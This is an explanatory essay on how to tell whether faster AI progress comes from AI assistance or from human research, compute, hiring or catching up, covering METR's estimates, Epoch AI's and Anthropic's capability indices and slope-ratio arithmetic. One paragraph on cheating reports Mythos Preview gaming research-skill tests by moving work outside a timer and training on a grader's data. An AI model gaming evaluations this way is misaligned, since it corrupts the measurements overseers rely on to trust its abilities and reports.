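# Attributing faster AI progress to AI assistance or to human research

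## What it means to credit a speed-up to AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now do part of this work with their own models, which write code, help with experiments and analyse results. If this help makes new models arrive sooner or turn out stronger, AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks of 2026 looking for this effect inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR offers the 80% figure only tentatively, and the faster pace alone can't show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

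An invented company shows why. For several years its models gained 10 points a year on a capability index, which is a single score for general ability that analysts estimate from a model's results on many benchmarks. Now they gain 20. Any of these could have happened:

- Engineers began handing their coding to AI agents, and the same staff now test far more ideas.
- A researcher found a better way of training models to reason, with no help from AI.
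- A new data centre opened, and the company trained its latest model with far more computing power than its usual yearly increase would have allowed.
- The company hired several hundred more researchers.

All four produce the same chart. (A single large training run should cause one jump and no lasting change of pace, but with only a few models on the chart, a jump looks much like a steeper line.) But they lead to very different forecasts. If AI assistance is the cause, the stronger models can assist more, and the pace may keep rising. A speed-up from a discovery lasts until the company has used up the discovery. One from bigger training runs lasts until the money or chips run out, and one from hiring lasts as long as there are good people left to hire.

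### What goes into AI progress

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide research into stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. People or AI systems can supply the labour at each stage. The experiments also need chips, which Tadepalli (2026) emphasises in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Research depends on both labour and chips, because someone has to come up with ideas worth testing and have the computing power to test them.

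Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, while training compute is the computing power used to train the model a company finally deploys. Confusing the two spoils the analysis. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli could accept that finding and still object, because his argument concerns experiment compute, which Anthropic had good reason to expand once AI made its researchers more productive.

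Data is another input to AI progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data accounts for much of what people have credited to better algorithms. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher. Credit for such gains is hard to assign because a model produced the training material but did no research. It seems most natural to count them under data and to keep "AI assistance" for models that do researchers' work, but an analyst should say which convention applies before quoting a percentage.

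Improvements in algorithms, data and methods all let a company reach a given capability with less training compute. That saving is software progress. Multiplying it by the training compute gives a measure of overall progress, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software progress

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from 2025, defines the growth in effective compute between an earlier, weaker model and a later, stronger one. It is how many times more compute than the earlier model used developers would have needed to match the later model, if they had only the algorithms of the earlier date and about three months to adapt them to a larger budget. For example, if the later model used twice the training compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute as the earlier ones for the same performance, effective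 compute grew fourfold.

Gains in effective compute multiply, so a change of pace changes the exponent. The study asked forecasters whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, tripling the pace would make it grow 64-fold a year (4 × 4 × 4), not twelvefold. For the invented company, if a gain of 10 index points corresponds to a fourfold increase in effective compute, a gain of 20 points corresponds to a sixteenfold increase.

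The definition is clear but hard to apply. It requires someone to decide when two very different models have "the same performance", and METR resorted to imagining a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Estimates of the yearly gain from software progress are also very uncertain. Those that Epoch AI collected for pre-training, the long first stage of training, range from about 1.1× to 300×. The essay's best guess for training as a whole is around 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

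The two factors in the formula are also not independent. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient when it used thirty times as many. So a company can record software progress just by training bigger models, even in a year when nobody there has a new idea.

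### Four questions that people run together

Crediting a speed-up to AI raises four questions: whether progress has sped up, how much faster researchers work, what share of the speed-up is due to AI, and whether AI could do the research alone. A yes or a large number for one question still leaves a wide range of possible answers to the others.

Progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI assistance. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of progress, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the measure's January 2026 update, reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that the pace will fall back once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable fraction of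 spending on compute. On that account, growth accelerated because companies were scaling up a new kind of training from a low base, which could have happened without AI doing any of the research.

AI assistance can also speed up researchers much more than it speeds up progress. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. An uplift of 4 means that the company would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI help but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. That is a bigger gain than having four times as many employees, and far bigger than having AI write most of the code. Even so, the essay estimates that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, because experiment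 compute would not have grown to match the faster staff, and some progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge.

The gap is wider still if one starts from code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered what an eightfold rise might imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good as the old, his simplest model gives an uplift of about 2.8. A conversion like the one Redwood Research uses then makes R&D about 1.8 times as fast. Some of his colleagues think he relies too much on a single metric. But the three figures can differ without anyone being mistaken, because they measure different things.

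AI assistance may even provide uplift without acceleration. If good ideas had become harder to find, the invented company might have slipped from 10 points a year to 7 without AI. Assistance that kept it at 10 would be adding 3 points a year, even though the trend line stayed straight.

AI's share of the speed-up can change while the pace stays high. METR's 80% applies to the acceleration at the time of its assessment in autumn 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so anyone quoting the share needs to give a date.

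AI can speed up research a good deal before it is able to do the research alone. METR (2026) made this point in May when it reviewed the R&D section of an Anthropic risk report, criticising the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It is disputed whether the reverse could happen, with AI able to do the research but the pace not much changed. In the 2025 forecasting study, eight specialists gave a median 20% chance to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the typical forecaster still thought a tripling unlikely. But doing the whole job takes more than doing well on month-long projects. Asked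 to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. The sample is tiny, and forecasts from 2025 are old for this field. Compute is one obvious reason why AI that could do the research might not speed it up much, and Chan and colleagues add the friction of fitting AI into an organisation's work.

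### A comparison with a world that nobody observes

To attribute part of a speed-up to AI is to compare the actual world with one in which the AI assistance is missing and to say how much slower progress would be there. Suppose that the invented company, now gaining 20 points a year, would gain 14 without the assistance. Of the 10 points that the acceleration added, 6 would be missing:

AI share = (20 − 14) / (20 − 10) = 60%

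The 14 is the difficult figure, because it depends on what else changes when the AI assistance is removed. Perhaps the company bought extra chips for experiments because its AI-assisted researchers had so much more to test. If the chips stay in the imagined world, the pace falls to 14. If they are removed too, because nobody would have bought them, the pace might fall to 10, and the AI share becomes 100%. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures what AI assistance contributes directly, while the second also includes everything that followed from it. Tadepalli thinks that AI uplift gave Anthropic its reason to expand experiment compute, but he counts the expansion as a separate cause and puts the AI share below 50%.

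The size of the speed-up credited to AI also depends on how much AI help the comparison removes. An acceleration is always relative to an earlier period, and researchers in 2024 and 2025 already had some help from models, so a fair comparison with those years removes only the help added since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to this. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This measures the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the gain over working without AI.

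Nobody can directly observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed if it had made the same purchases and hires but its staff had not used AI. Researchers can try to recreate the comparison on a small scale by asking people to do some tasks with AI and others without, but this has become hard to do well. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers were declining to join such an experiment because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up is too low.

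AI also changes which work people do. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay noted that even very fast humans would write less code than ordinary humans do with AI, because code would still take them a lot of effort and they would spend the time on other things. Kwa gives examples from his own office of work no one would have bothered to do without AI, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or a complete second statistical analysis as a single sanity check. Asking how long last week's work would have taken by hand therefore overstates the speed-up, because much of that work would not have been worth doing by hand.

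The possible causes of faster progress also rise together. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in the part of 2026 he had figures for. Revenue pays for compute, so these companies could afford many more chips in the same months that models became much more useful to their researchers. Anyone who simply compares progress before and after those months would credit AI assistance with the effects of both.

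Since the comparison has to be built out of indirect evidence, the order of work matters:

1. Establish that progress has sped up, by how much, and compared with which earlier period. The usual measure is a slope ratio, the rate at which a capability index rises after a chosen date divided by the rate before it.
2. Look for other causes, and ask of each whether its own growth changed. Training compute that has multiplied by the same factor every year helps to explain why the line goes up, but it cannot explain why the line became steeper.
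3. Measure researcher uplift, stating what the researchers would have had instead of today's models. Tests of AI on research tasks help here, mainly by showing which parts of the work it can take over.
4. Convert the uplift into a predicted acceleration, allowing for experiment compute and for the progress that comes from larger training runs. Then set the prediction against the slope ratio. If AI assistance should have made progress 1.3 times as fast and the index is rising twice as fast, something else is at work or one of the measurements is wrong.
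5. Divide the credit, and say what happens to compute and hiring in the world without the assistance. Some companies' safety policies set thresholds that depend on how much of an acceleration is due to AI, and there the choice made at this step can decide whether a company has crossed the line.

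## Measuring whether progress has sped up

No single benchmark can show whether AI progress has sped up over several years. Every model from 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to challenge today's models, and today's models answer almost everything correctly on the tests used in 2023. A capability index covers the whole period by combining many tests, each informative for a year or two. Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, and uses it in its safety assessments to check whether the pace of progress has changed.

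### From benchmark scores to a single number

A table with every model in the rows and every benchmark in the columns would be mostly empty. Developers run the tests that are current when they release a model, so two models from different years may have no test in common. Item response theory (IRT) is a way round this. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the two-parameter form, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

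P = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The ECI replaces the question with a whole benchmark, and the probability with the model's score on that benchmark. If a is 1, a model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

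Suppose that an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and that a is 1 throughout. Model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability is 1. Model B took only a hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we need to know before we can compare B with A. Model C took both benchmarks. It scored 88% on the easy one, so its ability is 2, and 27% on the hard one, so its ability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark's difficulty is therefore 3, and so is B's ability. This puts B two units ahead of A, even though they took different benchmarks.

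In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Models like C connect different groups of benchmarks, which puts them on a common scale. If only a few models connect two groups, a couple of odd results can shift all the abilities and difficulties estimated from one of the groups.

The equation fixes only the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero and the size of a unit are a matter of choice. Epoch AI sets both for the ECI by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The highest score Epoch AI published up to December 2025 was 154.0, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

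### How Anthropic's index differs

Anthropic introduced the AECI in April 2026 in the system card (the test results a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected partners. The index uses Epoch AI's method and combines Epoch's public data with Anthropic's own results. It covers roughly 300 models, most of them from the public data. It draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, while Todd counts 37 in Epoch's public index. His best guess is that Anthropic's set contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and that maths does more to separate the top models on the public index.

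Few models have been scored on both Anthropic's private tests and the public ones, so the two sets of tests are only weakly linked. Anthropic warns readers not to compare AECI scores directly with ECI scores. Todd had also heard that Anthropic mistakenly gave the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June 2024 version. The two are four points apart on the public index. When Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5 in July, it named the June 2024 version as the anchor. A wrong anchor shifts and stretches the whole scale evenly, which makes comparisons with the ECI unreliable but doesn't change the ratio between two slopes on the AECI.

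Anthropic computes its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars show how much a score depends on which of the company's benchmarks are included. If most of the benchmarks favour one kind of skill, the refits will share that bias and the bars will not show it.

### From the index to a slope ratio

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring configuration and keeps only the models that set a new record for the company. It plots their scores against time, picks a breakpoint, and fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after. The slope ratio is the second line's slope divided by the first's.

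The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, has figures that make the arithmetic easy to follow. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it. Dividing by the slope turns points into time:

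5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

1.0 / 13.6 ≈ 0.07 years, or a little under a month

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend. Opus 4.7 was on the trend, since a difference of one point is well within the error bars. The slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't set a record.

How large a slope ratio a five-month lead produces depends on how long the company took to build it up. Here is an illustration (Anthropic's own fit uses all the record-setting models, where this uses only two points). The late line starts exactly on the old trend at the breakpoint and ends at Mythos Preview, T years later. In that time the old trend would have risen by 13.6 × T points, and the late line rises by 5.8 more:

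slope ratio = (13.6T + 5.8) / 13.6T = 1 + 5.8 / 13.6T

For the same model and score, the ratio depends on how long the late period lasts. If it lasts half a year, the late line rises 12.6 points where the old trend would have risen 6.8, a ratio of about 1.85. If it lasts a year, the late line rises 19.4 points where the old trend would have risen 13.6, a ratio of 1.43.

Anthropic tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, lists the slopes from Anthropic's chart. The table compares them with the illustration's values for the same dates.

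| Breakpoint | Months until Mythos Preview | Ratio in the illustration | Anthropic's slopes, points a year | Anthropic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 14.8, then 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 15.5, then 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 15.7, then 67.4 | 4.28 |

The 4.28 ratio depends on one model that came two months after the breakpoint, so it doesn't show that anything sped up fourfold. The early slope also changed between the two cards. The line up to Opus 4.6 rose 15.7 points a year in the first and 13.6 in the second, presumably because Anthropic had updated the data or fitted the line differently. That revision alone would raise a ratio of 2.0 to 2.3.

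### A jump or a steeper line

The two-line fit turns a one-off jump into a steeper slope, so distinguishing a jump from a lasting speedup requires results from later models. If Mythos Preview was a single jump of 5.8 points and the old pace resumed, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. The ratio should then fall as the late period gets longer, to 1.43 after one year and 1.21 after two. If the pace has doubled, the gap should widen by 13.6 points every year.

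The next model to set a record was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic scored it at 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4), against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Both were above the old trend line by a similar amount. Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted upwards once and then continued at its old slope, which it took as evidence against self-reinforcing acceleration.

The scores fit a single jump, but they can hardly rule out a steeper slope. In three months, doubling the slope adds only 3.4 points, and Mythos 5's own score is uncertain by about plus or minus 4 points. Opus 5 then scored 162.1, statistically level with Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model to score above the trend, after Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had scored on it. Anthropic did not count this as a further change of slope, though it called the picture inconclusive. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated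 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a later METR estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since that month, which is higher than the 1.43-fold acceleration that a single jump of this size would show after a year.

### Epoch AI's test on four metrics

Anthropic's ratio covers one company. Epoch AI had earlier looked at the field as a whole, searching for a single change in how fast the best ECI score to date was rising. It found that the score rose 90% faster from April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a similar change, growing 40% faster from October 2024.

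But a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a line without one, because the fitting procedure can use the bend to chase noise. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted results that had played no part in fitting it. The study used four metrics:

- the ECI, with data back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% reliability
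- a maths index, which Epoch AI built with item response theory from several sets of competition and research-style problems
- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools

It fitted eight curves to each metric, with y as the score and t as the time in years:

- a straight line, y = a + bt
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer) and one for all the others
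- a straight line that may bend once, if the bend improves the fit by enough to justify the extra parameters
- five curves that grow steeper over time: y = a + t(b + c ln t), y = a + bt + ct², y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, y = a + be^(ct), and y = a + b/(t₀ − t), the last of which goes to infinity at a finite date

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024 and measured how badly each one missed the scores of the following months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated these steps until the data ran out. It compared the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. To check whether the best curve's ranking depended on a single AI model, Epoch AI dropped observations one at a time and counted how often another curve ranked first. It also repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between releases, because companies that release models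 more often can otherwise appear to be progressing faster.

Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Across the other three, the pair of separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on at least one metric, so the study gives much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for any particular growth rate.

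The test on unseen data guards against overfitting but not against hindsight in choosing the candidates. Nobody would have proposed separate lines for reasoning models in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI also concedes that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another: more computing power used for each answer, more reinforcement learning, and written-out reasoning.

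The exception may be as informative as the three metrics that agree. Companies had not been training models for anything like WeirdML's restricted conditions, whereas the other three metrics lean heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. (Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a real bend could have escaped it.)

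Anthropic's trend line starts with Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, so the "before" period in its ratio lies almost entirely inside the faster era that Epoch AI identified. A ratio of 2 on the AECI would therefore be a second acceleration.

### How much the ratio can bear

Anthropic's early line is based on eight models, and its late line on one to three. Anthropic argues that the old trend was so steady that a real departure should be visible even with few points. This is a reasonable argument for judging whether Mythos Preview was above the line, but it helps less with estimating the size of the ratio. The Mythos 5 card gives a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8 for the best version of Mythos Preview. If that uncertainty carries over to the 5.8-point gap, the ratio in the half-year illustration could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.4, without counting the uncertainty in the early slope.

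Placing a breakpoint where a chart appears to bend will produce a large ratio even when the bend is noise. Anthropic reduced this problem by reporting all three of its breakpoints. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each earlier release date, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. That is the right check, but the card gives no numbers from it. A better safeguard is to choose the breakpoint for a reason outside the chart, such as when staff first got a much stronger coding model, and then wait for enough later models to fit a line.

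Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to what Mythos Preview does well. Its May assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 provides a small, unplanned test of this, because it used 11 evaluations where previous launches had used 25. On the smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. That gap of 4.2 points is close to the gap of about 4.5 implied by their earlier distances from the trend line. The lead therefore didn't depend on the larger set, but Anthropic chose both sets, and the 11 tests may well miss the same abilities as the 25.

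More worryingly, the selection of benchmarks may change over time. When models become good at long coding tasks, people write more benchmarks of such tasks, because those still separate the best models. The index's measure of "general ability" then gradually becomes a measure of ability at long coding tasks, and models that are good at them rise above the old trend. Reasoning models and many benchmarks suited to them both appeared in the mid-2020s, which could explain some of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. Agreement among its metrics is only partly reassuring, because they favour similar skills.

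Saturation causes trouble at the top of the scale. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are easier than Mythos Preview's level. With a discrimination of 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and a model five units above should score 99.3%. A whole unit of ability now hangs on about one percentage point, where near the middle of the scale it would move the score by 23. A few questions with wrong answer keys can swamp that. For WeirdML, Epoch AI corrected for such limits by rescaling each score between the level that guessing would reach and the highest attainable level:

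corrected score = (raw score − guessing level) / (highest attainable score − guessing level)

Without such a correction, saturation will usually hide a speed-up, because the best models all score just below the ceiling. METR's time horizon has the same problem. Todd used its correlation with the AECI to estimate a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours.

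Because Anthropic keeps its tests private, outsiders can apply its method to public scores but can't reproduce its numbers. A company also tends to improve whatever it measures every day, so Anthropic's models may gain more on its internal benchmarks than elsewhere. But private questions are less likely to leak into training data, and Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely than the public one because he thinks coding and agentic work matter most for AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic also had little motive to exaggerate the ratio of 4.3 it published, since a high ratio brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

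Some outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the public trend, while Anthropic's chart shows a jump. They differ because Anthropic compares the model with its own earlier models, whereas the public trend follows the best model from any company. Epoch AI had published no official score for Mythos Preview when these estimates were made, so people converted Anthropic's AECI figures to the public scale and got about 161. As a commenter on Todd's essay noted, the conversion uses the same data as Anthropic's chart, so it isn't independent evidence against the jump.

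Epoch AI's published scores show how a score of 161 in April 2026 can be unremarkable for the field but well ahead of schedule for Anthropic. The best score from any company rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or about 16.6 points a year, and continuing at that pace would give roughly 160 by April 2026. Anthropic had further to go, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, about four points behind Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. A much larger training run is one possible reason Anthropic caught up. The public trend is the right comparison for judging whether AI progress in general has sped up. Anthropic's own past is a better comparison for judging the effect of its models on its research, provided that catching up is still considered as an explanation.

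### Whether index points are equal units

This arithmetic assumes that a rise from 150 to 160 is as much progress as a rise from 130 to 140, but the benchmark results don't guarantee this. In the IRT equation, the function σ determines how much ability each gain in score represents. With a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of ability. Other S-shaped functions could fit the scores about as well and would put the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them.

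A slope ratio compares distances between scores, so it depends on the choice of scale. The invented company's index rises by 10 points a year for two years and by 20 in the third. The table shows its four yearly models on the original index and on two rescaled versions.

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 120 | 130 | 140 | 160 | 2 |
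| Points above 140 count for half | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 1 |
| Capability doubles every 10 points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

The models come in the same order every time, and yet progress has held steady, doubled, or become eight times as fast.

Time horizons raise the same problem with real data. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, its graph gets steeper over time when plotted in hours but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI sensibly took logarithms before testing for acceleration, but in doing so it treated a constant doubling time as steady progress.

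There are decent replies, at least for Mythos Preview. Shifting or stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change the ratio, so only an uneven rescaling could. Anthropic's earlier models lie close to a straight line on the AECI, and a rescaling that keeps them on a straight line has to be nearly even across their range. It can therefore explain away the later jump only if each point suddenly starts to represent a smaller improvement just above Opus 4.6. That is possible, since benchmarks are scarcest there, but it would be quite a coincidence, and anyone who proposes it should have some evidence from the benchmarks themselves. The reply is weaker for Epoch AI's comparison of 2024 with earlier years, because the two periods lie on quite different stretches of the scale and rely on different tests.

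Another way to avoid choosing a scale is to use only the order of the models and their release dates. On the public index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about level with OpenAI's o3, five and a half months after it, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out level with GPT-5, three and a half months after it. Rescaling the index can't change those lags, but they are uncertain because the scores are. If the lags keep shrinking, Anthropic is gaining on its rivals. They can't show whether the leading company has sped up, because no company is ahead of it to compare it with. Measuring that requires an analyst to choose a scale and defend it. Effective compute is the natural candidate because a doubling has a definite meaning there, but using it requires a separate estimate of how much compute an index point corresponds to at each level. Until someone has made that estimate, it is safer to report the ratio on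 more than one plausible scale and to put little weight on an acceleration that appears on only one of them.

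## Checking for causes other than AI assistance

AI assistance is only one possible cause of a slope ratio worth explaining. The table lists the others, with evidence that would support or count against each.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | Training compute grew faster than the company's usual yearly increase, and smaller models from the same months stay on the old trend | Models of the old size rise above the trend too |
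| More staff or experiment compute | Hiring, or the number of chips reserved for experiments, rose faster than usual some months before the bend | Both grew at their usual rate |
| A new training method | Models trained with it pull away from models trained without it, mostly on the skills it targets | All models speed up, on all kinds of task |
| More computing power per answer | The lead shrinks when every model gets the same budget per question | The lead survives equal budgets |
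| Catching up with rivals | The company started behind, and its pace drops once it draws level | The company was already in front, or keeps its pace after passing the others |
| Tuning to benchmarks | The gain is smaller on new tests that the developers have never seen | New tests show the same gain |
| A human breakthrough | Records show that people had the idea, and test runs without it lose much of the gain | AI supplied the idea, or the idea accounts for little of the gain |

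These causes overlap. A human breakthrough usually reaches a model as a new training method, and a company that is catching up often does so with a bigger training run. AI assistance can also work through any of these causes, for instance if AI agents write the software that lets a company train on twice as many chips. So knowing what changed in the model doesn't settle who or what deserves the credit.

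Outsiders rarely know how much training compute a company used, so they use proxies. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as its predecessor and infers that it is about five times as large. But price is only a rough guide, because companies also set it for commercial reasons. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google launched Argon at a 50% discount, so running one of the testing firm's tasks cost $1.99 and would cost $3.98 on the same model after the discount ended. Spending on chips is a similarly poor proxy for experiment compute. Todd reports that the cost of renting chips rose by about 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. A company that spent 30% more over those months might have had no more computing power than before.

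Letting a model write more before answering uses more computing power and can also raise its score without any advance in training. Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it wrote an average of 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Anthropic's index uses each model's best-scoring configuration, so it will include gains from writing more.

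Argon scored 53, which was 23 points above Google's previous large model, from more than seven months earlier. This only brought Google level with OpenAI, though it is an enormous jump on a chart of Google's large models alone. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had already scored 41, so nearly half of the gain came before Argon.

When one company overtakes another, the trend for the whole field can steepen even if neither company speeds up. Suppose one company is at 140 points and gains 10 a year, while another is at 128 and gains 16. The second catches up after two years, and from then on the highest score rises by 16 points a year instead of 10. Todd sees something similar in revenue. OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases.

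Cheating is the extreme case of a score rising without a matching rise in ability. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview moved a timed function's work outside the timer. In another test, it found the grader's data and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded those runs after its checks flagged them. Ordinary tuning to benchmarks is harder to catch because it leaves nothing odd in the transcript.

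### The shift to reasoning models

The best-documented speed-up with a cause other than AI assistance came in 2024 with reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models in Epoch AI's comparison. Companies were working on both kinds of model in the same period, presumably with the same AI tools. If better assistants had been the cause, the non-reasoning models should have sped up as well. (The comparison isn't perfect, since companies probably moved their best people and many of their chips to the reasoning models.)

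The gains also appeared in maths and programming, where one would expect reinforcement learning to produce them, but not on WeirdML's unusual coding tasks. The timing doesn't fit AI assistance either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so its researchers had developed the method with assistants from 2023 and early 2024, which could help with short pieces of code but could not run a research project. Several changes that arrived together caused the gains, and none of them required AI to have done any research.

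A one-off cause can produce a lasting change of slope as well as a single jump, so a steeper slope alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself. Reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper line, because companies could keep scaling up the new method for a year or more after they found it. If that scaling runs out, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts, the slope will fall back even while AI assistance keeps improving. To check a later speed-up, an analyst can repeat Epoch AI's comparison by sorting models according to whether developers used the suspected method and fitting a line to each group.

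### Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported the upward bend in its index and argued that it did not come from AI doubling the company's pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to particular research advances, and the people involved confirmed that they had made these without significant help from the models of the time, which were weaker than Mythos Preview.

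People who make an advance know roughly when they had the idea, who suggested it and which experiment convinced them. They would almost certainly remember if a model had proposed the central idea. They are much worse at judging how long the work would have taken without AI. A researcher may correctly say that an idea was her own, even though the advance arrived five weeks sooner because AI tools let her finish eight weeks of experiments in three. METR made a related criticism of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

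An accurate account of the identified gains might still not explain the whole bend. If the human advances were worth 3 of the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat the old trend, the other 2.8 would still amount to a lead of about two and a half months. Anthropic did not publish such a breakdown, the number of people it interviewed, or what it counted as significant help. It withheld the nature of the advances because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but the part of the system card it cites for this describes how outsiders tested the model's abilities and contains no verdict on the explanation.

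So the public has to take Anthropic's word, and Anthropic had an interest in the answer because a doubling caused by AI would have mattered for its safety policy. To its credit, the company calls the interviews the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly. It also says it is less confident that Mythos Preview falls below the policy's threshold than it was for any earlier model.

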